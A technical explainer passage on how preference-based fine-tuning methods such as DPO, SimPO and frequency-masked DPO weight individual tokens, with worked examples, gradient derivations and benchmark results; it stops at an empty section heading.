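# Selecting which tokens to reinforce in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

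## How preference training treats the tokens of a response

Preference-based fine-tuning usually comes after a large language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. A developer compares two answers to a prompt, records which is better, and adjusts the model to favour answers like the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of human preferences that are hard to quantify.

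Each preference judgment compares two whole answers. A three-hundred-word answer may be preferred because of a single correct name, but the standard methods give every token in it, including the commas, the same coefficient in the training objective. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.) Since 2024, researchers have proposed rules for choosing among the tokens. Some select tokens by how common they are. Others use a second language model that marks the important passages, a trained scorer, or signals from the model being trained and from the pair of answers itself. Most of the evidence comes from models of roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, and whether it carries over to the largest models is an open question.

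### Preference pairs and DPO

Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary whose entries are not always words. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, list a full stop and a full stop followed by a line break as separate entries in the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. Each vocabulary entry is a token type, and each occurrence of it in a response is a token position.

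A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token type, given the prompt and the tokens already in place. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, which lets us speak of a token's share in the objective.

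A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$ ($w$ for winning, $l$ for losing). In the early datasets, human annotators compared the responses. In most popular datasets today, according to Lambert, a strong language model rates them. Researchers also commonly sample the responses from the model they are about to train. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per prompt, used a trained scorer to rank them, and kept the best as preferred and the worst as rejected.

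The training itself uses two models. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the policy before training, and is the baseline for measuring how much the policy changes.

Until 2023 the usual route from such pairs to a better policy had two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, which outputs one number for a whole response. They then used reinforcement learning to make the policy write responses with a high reward, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known formula, and one can solve that formula for the reward:

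$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving only the policy and the reference model. Training then becomes classification on a fixed set of response pairs.

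This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). It has not replaced reinforcement learning. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning performs slightly better, and attributes DPO's wide use to its simplicity. He also holds that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, which is a reason for caution when a new token selector improves results by only a point or two.

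### The loss and its gradient, token by token

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the token at position $t$ after the prompt and the preceding tokens, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the reference model gives the same token there. The token log-ratio is

$$a_t = \log p_t - \log q_t$$

A positive value means that the policy now gives the token more probability than the reference model does in the same context. A log-ratio of 0.8, for instance, means about 2.2 times the probability.

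DPO adds up the log-ratios of each response, subtracts one sum from the other and multiplies by $\beta$. The result is the margin:

$$m = \beta \left[ \sum_t a_t^w - \sum_t a_t^l \right]$$

The loss for the pair is $\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The loss is large when the margin is negative and approaches zero as the margin grows.

The gradient takes two steps. Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives $-\sigma'(m)/\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma'(m) = \sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ and $1-\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)$, this equals $-\sigma(-m)$. Then comes the gradient of the margin with respect to $\theta$, in which the reference terms vanish because the reference model does not change. Together:

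$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l) \right]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each term of the preferred response pushes its token's probability up, and each term of the rejected response pushes its token's down. All the terms have the same multiplier, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

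The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gate. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, the margin is zero and the gate is one half. The gate shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to favour the preferred response more than the reference model does, and rises towards one if the policy shifts towards the rejected response instead. The reference model affects the gradient only through the gate.

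Without the gate, training can make a model's output degenerate into repetition. Rafailov and colleagues also trained models with an older objective that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this factor. When asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. The objective had no mechanism to stop lowering the probability of rejected responses. Even with the gate, the loss constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the preferred response can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

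Tokens with equal coefficients can still receive gradients of different sizes. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score in the network is one minus its probability. This is 0.01 for a token at 99 percent and 0.7 for a token at 30 percent, so DPO already does little directly to tokens to which the policy assigns high probability. A token's log-ratio enters the gradient only through the gate, which all the tokens in the pair share, so Lambert is imprecise in writing that tokens receive different gradients according to how much they contributed to the margin. The differences come from the token's current probability and its context, neither of which measures whether the token made the response better.

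### A worked example

The following pair is fictional, numbers included, and treats each word or mark as one token. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia.

| Position | Preferred response | Log-ratio | Rejected response | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.1 | The | 0.1 |
| 2 | capital | 0.1 | capital | 0.1 |
| 3 | is | 0.2 | is | 0.2 |
| 4 | Canberra | 0.8 | Sydney | -0.4 |
| 5 | , | 0.4 | . | 0.2 |
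| 6 | not | 0.3 | | |
| 7 | Sydney | -0.1 | | |
| 8 | . | 0.2 | | |
| Sum | | 2.0 | | 0.2 |

With $\beta = 1$, the margin is $2.0 - 0.2 = 1.8$ and the gate is $\sigma(-1.8) = 0.142$. The policy already separates the two answers fairly well, so the update has shrunk to less than a third of its initial strength. If an annotator had swapped the labels by mistake, the margin would be $-1.8$ and the gate 0.858, making the update six times as strong as the one for the correctly labeled pair.

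In practice $\beta$ is much smaller. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, which would make the margin here 0.18 and the gate 0.455. But real responses are hundreds of tokens long, so their sums can be far larger than the ones in this example.

A human reader would say that one response is preferred because of "Canberra" and the other is rejected because of "Sydney" at position 4. DPO does not give these tokens extra weight. The comma after "Canberra" has the same coefficient as "Canberra" itself, and it contributes half as much to the margin because its log-ratio is 0.4.

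### Hard masks and soft weights

To reinforce a token is to give its term in the preferred response a positive coefficient, so that training directly pushes its probability up. Standard DPO reinforces every token of the preferred response. A selector is any rule that decides which tokens get this treatment and how strongly. In its general form it puts a coefficient on each log-ratio:

$$m = \beta \left[ \sum_t w_t\, a_t^w - \sum_t v_t\, a_t^l \right]$$

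If training treats the coefficients $w_t$ and $v_t$ as constants, they also multiply the matching terms of the gradient. They form a hard mask if they can only be 0 or 1, and are soft weights if they can also take values between 0 and 1 or above 1. For example, a soft weight of 0.5 on the comma would halve both its contribution to the margin and its direct contribution to the gradient.

A hard mask removes a token's term from the score but keeps the token in the text. If the comma in the example has coefficient 0, the policy still conditions on it when predicting "not", "Sydney" and the full stop. The comma also stays in the vocabulary, so the policy still assigns it a probability at every position. Saini and colleagues stress that their own mask keeps the full context and the full vocabulary.

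A masked token's probability can still change, because zero weight removes only the direct push on it. The same parameters produce the probabilities at every position, so an update computed from "Canberra" or "not" will usually shift the comma's probability too, in a direction nobody chose. When training raises the probability of an unmasked token, the combined probability of the alternatives at that position, which include the comma, must fall.

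Masking tokens also changes the gate, which multiplies every remaining term. If a hard mask drops the comma and both full stops, the preferred sum falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the rejected sum from 0.2 to 0, and the margin from 1.8 to 1.4. The gate then rises from 0.142 to 0.198, so the multiplier on each remaining term grows by about 39 percent. Saini and colleagues give the general form, in which masking changes the gate from $\sigma(-k-h)$ to $\sigma(-k)$, where $k$ is the retained tokens' contribution to the margin and $h$ is the masked tokens' contribution. Masking lowers the gate when $h$ is negative. Some of a selector's gain over DPO may therefore come from the changed gate, so comparing the selector with a random mask tests the selection rule better than comparing it with plain DPO.

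### The shared opening

Both responses begin with "The capital is". The prompt and preceding tokens are the same at these three positions, so the policy's probabilities and the log-ratios are also the same. The opening adds 0.4 to each response's sum and therefore cancels out of the margin. Its gradient terms also cancel exactly, because DPO raises the opening's log-probability in the preferred response and lowers it by the same amount in the rejected one.

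Gradients from matching tokens cancel only up to the point where the two responses diverge. Both responses end with a full stop at a log-ratio of 0.2, so the full stops have no net effect on the margin. However, one follows "not Sydney" and the other follows "The capital is Sydney", and because of these different contexts their gradients do not fully cancel. "Sydney" also occurs in both responses, but the two positions share only the token type.

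A shared opening token cancels out only if it has the same weight in the preferred and rejected responses. Otherwise, its net contribution depends on the difference between the two weights. A rule that weights tokens only by type, such as a list of common words, preserves the cancellation because it gives the token the same weight in both responses. So does a rule that uses only the shared context.

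A rule that weights the two responses separately can raise or lower the probability of text they share. Suppose a selector keeps only "Canberra" in the preferred response and leaves the rejected response at full weight. The preferred score is 0.8, the rejected score is still 0.2, the margin is 0.6 and the gate is 0.354. "The capital is" now appears in the gradient with a negative sign and nothing to offset it, so training directly lowers the probability of a good opening that the preferred response also uses. If the weights were swapped, training would raise that probability, also without good reason.

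### SimPO's length average

SimPO, a widely used variant of DPO, weights the two sides differently whenever their lengths differ. Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model and scored a response by the average log-probability of its tokens under the policy:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss is $-\log \sigma(s(x,y^w) - s(x,y^l) - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a margin that the score difference must exceed before the loss becomes small. Two objections to DPO motivated this design. First, DPO's score does not match the average log-probability that roughly guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own score, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. Second, long responses contribute more terms to DPO's gradient, so they can dominate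 the update.

SimPO performs much worse without the averaging. For Mistral-7B trained from its base version, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent, and the model began to write long, repetitive text.

SimPO still gives every token within a response the same weight, so it doesn't select some tokens over others. But the weight differs between the two responses when their lengths differ. In the Canberra example, each preferred token has the coefficient 1/8 and each rejected token 1/5, before the common factors. The shared opening therefore has a net coefficient of 0.125 - 0.2 = -0.075, and SimPO lowers its probability. If the preferred response were the shorter one, SimPO would raise it. This follows from the formula alone, and the effect is probably very small when long responses share only their first few words.

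### The chat benchmarks

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments on token selection, and a language model grades the answers in all three. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, and the judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024).

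Judges tend to like long answers, and AlpacaEval 2 tries to correct for this with the length-controlled win rate, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length between the answers, and the win rate is the average of these predictions with length controlled for. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The original Arena-Hard has no such correction.

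There is some reason to trust language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, claims 98.6 percent agreement with the Chatbot Arena rankings. But a benchmark that ranks quite different chatbots correctly may not be able to distinguish two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model trained with slightly different losses, and MT-Bench mostly cannot. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine methods, all nine resulting models scored between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9 to 44.7 percent. Even on AlpacaEval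 2, the standard deviation of a raw win rate was around one point.

The chat benchmarks also don't measure whether a model gets worse at other tasks. In the same experiment, DPO improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chat scores but reduced the share of problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, from 68.7 percent to 49.8 percent.

Scores also differ between papers, and sometimes so does the ranking of the methods. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported length-controlled win rates of 44.7 percent for SimPO and 40.3 percent for DPO. Saini and colleagues started from the same model and sampled their pairs in the same way, but used a different reward model to rank the responses. They reported 48.5 percent for SimPO and 50.4 percent for DPO.

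## What makes a token worth reinforcing

Researchers describe the tokens they want to reinforce as important, critical or key, but these words cover at least four different properties. A token may be part of why the annotator preferred the response. It may distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. The policy may still give it a low probability. Or raising its probability may do little harm to other tokens.

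The comma and the "not" in "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." show that these properties do not always coincide. Suppose the policy gives the comma a probability of 20 percent after "Canberra", where a full stop would be more common, and then gives "not" a probability of 60 percent.

| Property | Comma | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the preference | No | Depends on the test |
| Distinguishes the two responses | Yes | Yes |
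| New to the policy | Mostly (20 percent) | Partly (60 percent) |
| Safe to train on | Unclear | Unclear |

The comma is not a reason to prefer this answer, but whether "not" is one depends on how we test it. If we delete everything between "Canberra" and the full stop, the answer is still correct and still better than "The capital is Sydney.", so "not" looks irrelevant. If we replace "not" with "and", the answer becomes false. A causal definition of importance therefore has to specify what replaces the token, if anything.

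The rejected response contains neither token, so a rule that compares the two texts would pick both. Rules that favor large log-ratios or low probabilities would both rank the comma (log-ratio 0.4) above "not" (0.3). Either token might be unsafe to reinforce. Raising the comma's probability might make the policy continue after other short answers where it should stop, and raising the probability of "not" might produce unrequested corrections such as "Paris, not Lyon". Nobody can tell from the text whether either would happen, because that depends on how the network's parameters link these contexts.

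### How concentrated the signal is

The usual argument for selection is that a minority of tokens accounts for most of a preference. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, tried to measure this by having GPT-4 assign a reward to each token in 1,000 samples from an instruction-following dataset and a question-answering dataset. In the preferred responses of the instruction-following data, the highest-reward 35.6 percent of tokens held 80 percent of the total reward. On average, a token in this group had about seven times as much reward as a token outside it. In the question-answering data, the highest-reward half of the tokens held just over 80 percent.

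Sorting makes even random scores look concentrated. If GPT-4 had given every token a random number between 0 and 1, the top 55 percent of tokens would have held 80 percent of the total score. Compared with that, the instruction-following scores are clearly concentrated, but the question-answering scores are barely distinguishable from random. The scores are also only GPT-4's judgment of which tokens mattered, not the result of changing tokens and checking whether the preference stayed the same.

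Training results are a second kind of evidence. SePO, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses a small DPO-trained model to select tokens. When they raised the share of selected tokens from a tenth to a half of each response, the length-controlled win rate of LLaMA2-Chat-7B on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.37 to 14.8 percent. Adding more tokens left it at about 14.7 percent. Half the tokens were therefore enough, but the plateau alone doesn't show that those particular tokens were needed, because a response's tokens may be so redundant that many other halves would have worked.

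### Shallow preference signals

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, used a cruder selector: they kept only the first 50, 40, 33 or 25 percent of both responses in each pair. They used the shortened pairs to train reward models from Gemma-2b-it and to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and the DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge.

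| Share of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork data | Reward model, UltraFeedback data | Reward model, RLHFlow data | DPO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 25.2 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 21.1 |

Training on only the first quarter of the responses brought no gain over the model's AlpacaEval 2 score of 21.5 before DPO, and adding the second half brought no measurable gain on that benchmark. The reward-model totals are harder to interpret because they combine large shifts in accuracy across types of question. With 40 percent of the Skywork responses, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 81.0 percent on reasoning questions but fell from 80.7 to 70.4 percent on ordinary chat.

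Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model, token by token, on 1,000 instructions. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of a response and became more alike as it went on. One likely reason is that the opening settles much of what follows. In their example, a model is asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The first sentence gives the answer, and the explanation after it only has to be consistent with that answer. So an early token may matter because of the text it leads to, even when the annotator chose the response for that later text.

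Position is a crude way to select tokens. If we cut each response in the Canberra pair to half its length, we keep "The capital is Canberra" from one and "The capital" from the other, and lose the incorrect "Sydney". Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened responses is a shallow form of alignment that may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

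### How the preferred response loses probability

Treating all tokens equally is wasteful because the signal is uneven. Some researchers think it also does damage, by making the preferred response less probable even while the margin improves. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens.

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected response's. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

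$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the gate. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when both responses pull the same parameters in the same direction. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred response gains probability only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response loses probability only if it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. The difference between the log-probabilities grows either way, by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$.

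If a model has two parameters, with $g_w = (2, 0)$, $g_l = (3, 1)$ and $C = 0.1$, the squared lengths are 4 and 10, and the inner product is 6. The preferred log-probability changes by $0.1 \times (4 - 6) = -0.2$ and the rejected one by $0.1 \times (6 - 10) = -0.4$. Both responses become less probable, but the loss falls because the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 0.2. Swapping the two gradients would make both responses more probable. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer, which makes it more common for both probabilities to fall. They saw this happen when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO to summarise forum posts.

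Their explanation for large inner products involves individual tokens. Suppose that two responses differ only in one token in the middle. In a simplified model, a DPO step leaves the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises the preferred token, and lowers the shared tokens after it. The shared tokens fall because they are usually more probable after the right word than after the wrong one. For instance, say both capital-city answers continued with the same sentence about parliament, and each of its tokens had a probability of 90 percent after "Canberra" and 70 percent after "Sydney". The push on a token's raw score is one minus its probability, so the preferred response pushes each score up by 0.1 and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.3.

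Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position and the two contexts share their scores. Each shared token's log-probability in the preferred response then falls by 0.04 units, while that of "Canberra" rises by one unit if the two cities started out equally likely. An ending of 25 shared tokens cancels this gain, and a longer ending makes the preferred response as a whole less probable.

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, a very small early language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred response became more probable. When both responses ended in "sentiment", the preferred one became less probable, and it fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" partly opposed each other, while those of matching words were often almost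 parallel. They concluded that a loss should compare only the tokens that differ significantly, and sketched such a loss with a learned mask.

However, their formal condition, applied to the measured gradients, wrongly predicted that the preferred responses with extra words would still gain probability. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the small-step approximation. The experiment supports the link between shared endings and falling probability better than it supports the exact inequality.

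### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. They call it benign if the lost probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tested three models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. Each DPO run used a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to variants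 of "Yes", such as "yes".

A language model computes a token's raw score as the inner product of the network's internal state and the token's output vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with negation.

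For example, suppose "No" has the output vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (-1, -0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, -1). A step of size one in this direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 53% |
| Never | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | 30% | 44% |

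"No" went from 6 times as probable as "Never" to about 16 times as probable, which improved the preference loss, but the model also became more likely to give the opposite answer.

This counts against the view that equal treatment of tokens causes the damage, because the preferred token lost probability even in one-token responses, which have no commas or shared endings to mask. Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts that the preferred token in a one-token response gains probability, but it assumes that the network's internal states stay fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues let them change.

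Razin and colleagues found a similar problem with full-length responses. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by how similar the two responses were. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict which pairs caused displacement, but a score based on the model's internal states did. The score sums the internal states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. It resembles Yuan and colleagues' condition, with internal states in place of gradients. A selector that masks visibly matching words may therefore miss much of the similarity that predicts displacement.

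The most serious result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs that favoured refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. This remedy selects whole pairs and leaves the token weights equal. They also note that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, because DPO tends to work well there.

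### Whether DPO already assigns credit

A more basic objection to token selection is that DPO might already favor the tokens that matter without any labels, because tokens with equal coefficients can still differ in their influence on training. A comma appears in both preferred and rejected responses, so over thousands of pairs, the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it should largely cancel. But updates against a recurring false statement push in the same direction, so they add up.

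*From r to Q* (2024) offers the best-known evidence that DPO can distribute a reward for the whole response to its key tokens. It compared a summary with a false version that gave a more senior job and a higher salary, computing each token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, under a DPO-trained model. The tokens of the false statements stood out, while the others had similar values in both versions. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites this work for the same claim. SePO also depends on it, since it uses the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model to choose tokens for training another model.

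But the summary test was a qualitative check, and a similar one gave less clear results. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Some of the highest log-ratios fell on words that express an opinion, such as "pretty" and "weak", but isolated tokens elsewhere also had high values. They called the pattern inconsistent and argued that DPO would benefit from a more explicit signal.

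The objection also has a logical gap. The log-ratios measure what training has already changed, and apart from their effect on the shared gate, they don't determine which tokens DPO pushes next. A trained model's log-ratios may therefore pick out the right tokens even though much of its training went into the wrong ones.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the log-ratios during DPO and found that the tokens with the largest values kept changing. Earlier researchers had found high values on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to noise early in training. They then updated the token weights during training using the policy's current log-ratios, adjusted for the reference model's uncertainty. In a separate run of this method, only 33.6 percent of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20 percent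 expected by chance.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.8 percent for DPO, 41.2 percent with fixed token weights and 50.6 percent with the changing weights. If DPO already distributed credit as well as it could, reweighting by its own log-ratios should not have helped this much. The gain also suggests that the objection is partly right, because the log-ratios must contain some useful information about tokens. But these win rates are not corrected for length, and with the changing weights the same model scored only 6.9 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.2 under DPO and 7.9 before preference training. That drop is large because most methods score about the same on MT-Bench. On two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, the method beat DPO by 4.6 and 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 without a comparable loss on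 MT-Bench.

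## Selecting tokens by how often they occur

The selectors that take the least compute use neither a second model nor the policy's probabilities. They count how often each token type occurs in the training data and derive the weights from the counts. In September 2026, Saini and colleagues proposed a very simple rule of this kind, which leaves the most common types out of the DPO score. They call it Frequency-Hard DPO or ADPO (anisotropic DPO), where "anisotropic" means only that tokens get unequal coefficients.

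### How Frequency-Hard DPO works

Before training starts, the method takes the first 4,000 training pairs, truncates long ones, and counts every token type in both responses. If type $v$ occurs $c_i^w(v)$ times in the preferred response of pair $i$ and $c_i^l(v)$ times in the rejected one, its frequency is

$$f(v) = \frac{\sum_i \left[ c_i^w(v) + c_i^l(v) \right]}{\sum_u \sum_i \left[ c_i^w(u) + c_i^l(u) \right]}$$

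where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. A type gets weight 0 if its frequency is above 0.002, which means that it makes up more than one in 500 response tokens. Every other type gets weight 1, including types that never occurred in the 4,000 pairs. For Llama 3 the mask contains 50 types, among them "the", "and", "is", the comma, the full stop, several kinds of line break and the asterisks that mark bold text. Models with different vocabularies split text differently, so Saini and colleagues repeat the count for each one.

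Training then proceeds as in DPO, except that these weights multiply the log-ratios in both responses. The weights stay fixed during training, and the masked tokens stay in the context and in the vocabulary. The method doesn't scale up the remaining terms to compensate for the masked ones. If neither response contains a retained token, the margin is zero, the loss is $\log 2$, and the pair contributes no gradient.

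In the Canberra pair, the mask drops "The", "is", the comma and the full stops. The log-ratios of the remaining tokens add up to 1.1 in the preferred response ("capital", "Canberra", "not" and "Sydney") and -0.3 in the rejected response ("capital" and "Sydney"). With $\beta = 1$, the margin is 1.4 and the gate 0.198, just as when only the punctuation was masked, because "The" and "is" each had the same log-ratio in both responses. Training again pushes the kept tokens about 39 percent harder than DPO does. These include "Canberra" and the wrong "Sydney", but also "not".

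### Counting without looking at the labels

Because the formula adds the counts from both responses, swapping the preferred and rejected responses doesn't change any frequency. A wrong label therefore can't change which tokens the mask keeps, but it still makes training push those tokens in the wrong direction.

A label-aware rule would compare the two sides instead. Let $p_w(v)$ be the share of all preferred-response tokens that are of type $v$, and $p_l(v)$ the same for rejected responses. The skew

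$$d(v) = \frac{p_w(v) - p_l(v)}{p_w(v) + p_l(v)}$$

is 1 for a type that occurs only in preferred responses, 0 for one that is equally common in both, and -1 for one that occurs only in rejected responses. If an emoji made up 0.3 percent of preferred tokens and 0.1 percent of rejected ones, its skew would be 0.5. A selector could reinforce the types with the highest skew.

The danger is that such token types may be marks of style. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct and always labelled Gemma's answer as preferred because Gemma was the stronger model. The preferred answers contained more emojis, and models trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO picked up the stylistic difference. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2 to 10.3 percent. When a reward model labelled the same pairs, the win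 rate rose to 20.0 percent.

A rule that favoured high skew would have put extra weight on those emojis. Frequency-Hard DPO gives them no extra weight, but they keep their full coefficient because no emoji is common enough to appear on its published lists.

### Whether common tokens carry any preference signal

The argument for the mask is that common types take up much of both responses without distinguishing them. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, 69 types make up 55.1 percent of all response tokens under the Qwen vocabulary. They also make up 85.9 percent of the overlap between the two responses in a pair. Saini and colleagues measure this overlap by taking the smaller of each type's two counts. In pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, which are closer to the training data, the masks cover a smaller share, with 36 to 41 percent of tokens and 47 to 52 percent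 of the overlap, depending on the vocabulary.

High overlap by itself proves little, because a common word is likely to appear in any two long texts. Whether common types occur more often on one side matters more. The average absolute skew was 0.015 for the frequent types in the Qwen vocabulary and 0.075 for random sets of types that covered equally many tokens. But this comparison is biased against common types, because a type that occurs exactly once has an absolute skew of 1 whatever it means, which makes rare types look informative by accident.

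Saini and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they estimated each type's skew on one set of pairs and checked whether it recurred in another. For Llama 3, the recurring signal was about five times as strong per token in the retained types as in the masked ones. Since the masked types cover 36 percent of the tokens, they would hold only roughly a tenth of the total signal. The test ignores word order, so it can't detect a common word that matters because of its position.

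In a separate experiment, Saini and colleagues used PairRM, a ready-made reward model that compares two responses, to score held-out HH-RLHF pairs in full and after different deletions. They then compared its rankings with the human labels.

| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with human labels | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens deleted | 61.4% | 0.97 |
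| Equally many random tokens deleted | 56.67% | 0.60 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |

Deleting frequent tokens did less harm than deleting random ones, which supports the mask. The near-chance result for frequent tokens alone is weaker evidence. In the Canberra pair, PairRM would have to choose between "The is , ." and "The is .", and it would probably do badly with any such string. The test lacks a fair comparison with fragments made of the same number of random tokens.

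The fragment test also edits the text, whereas the mask leaves it intact. An isolated "and" is uninformative, but replacing "or" with "and" in a complete sentence can change its meaning. So the test can't measure how much signal the common tokens' log-ratios carry in their normal context.

### What the gradient diagnostic measures

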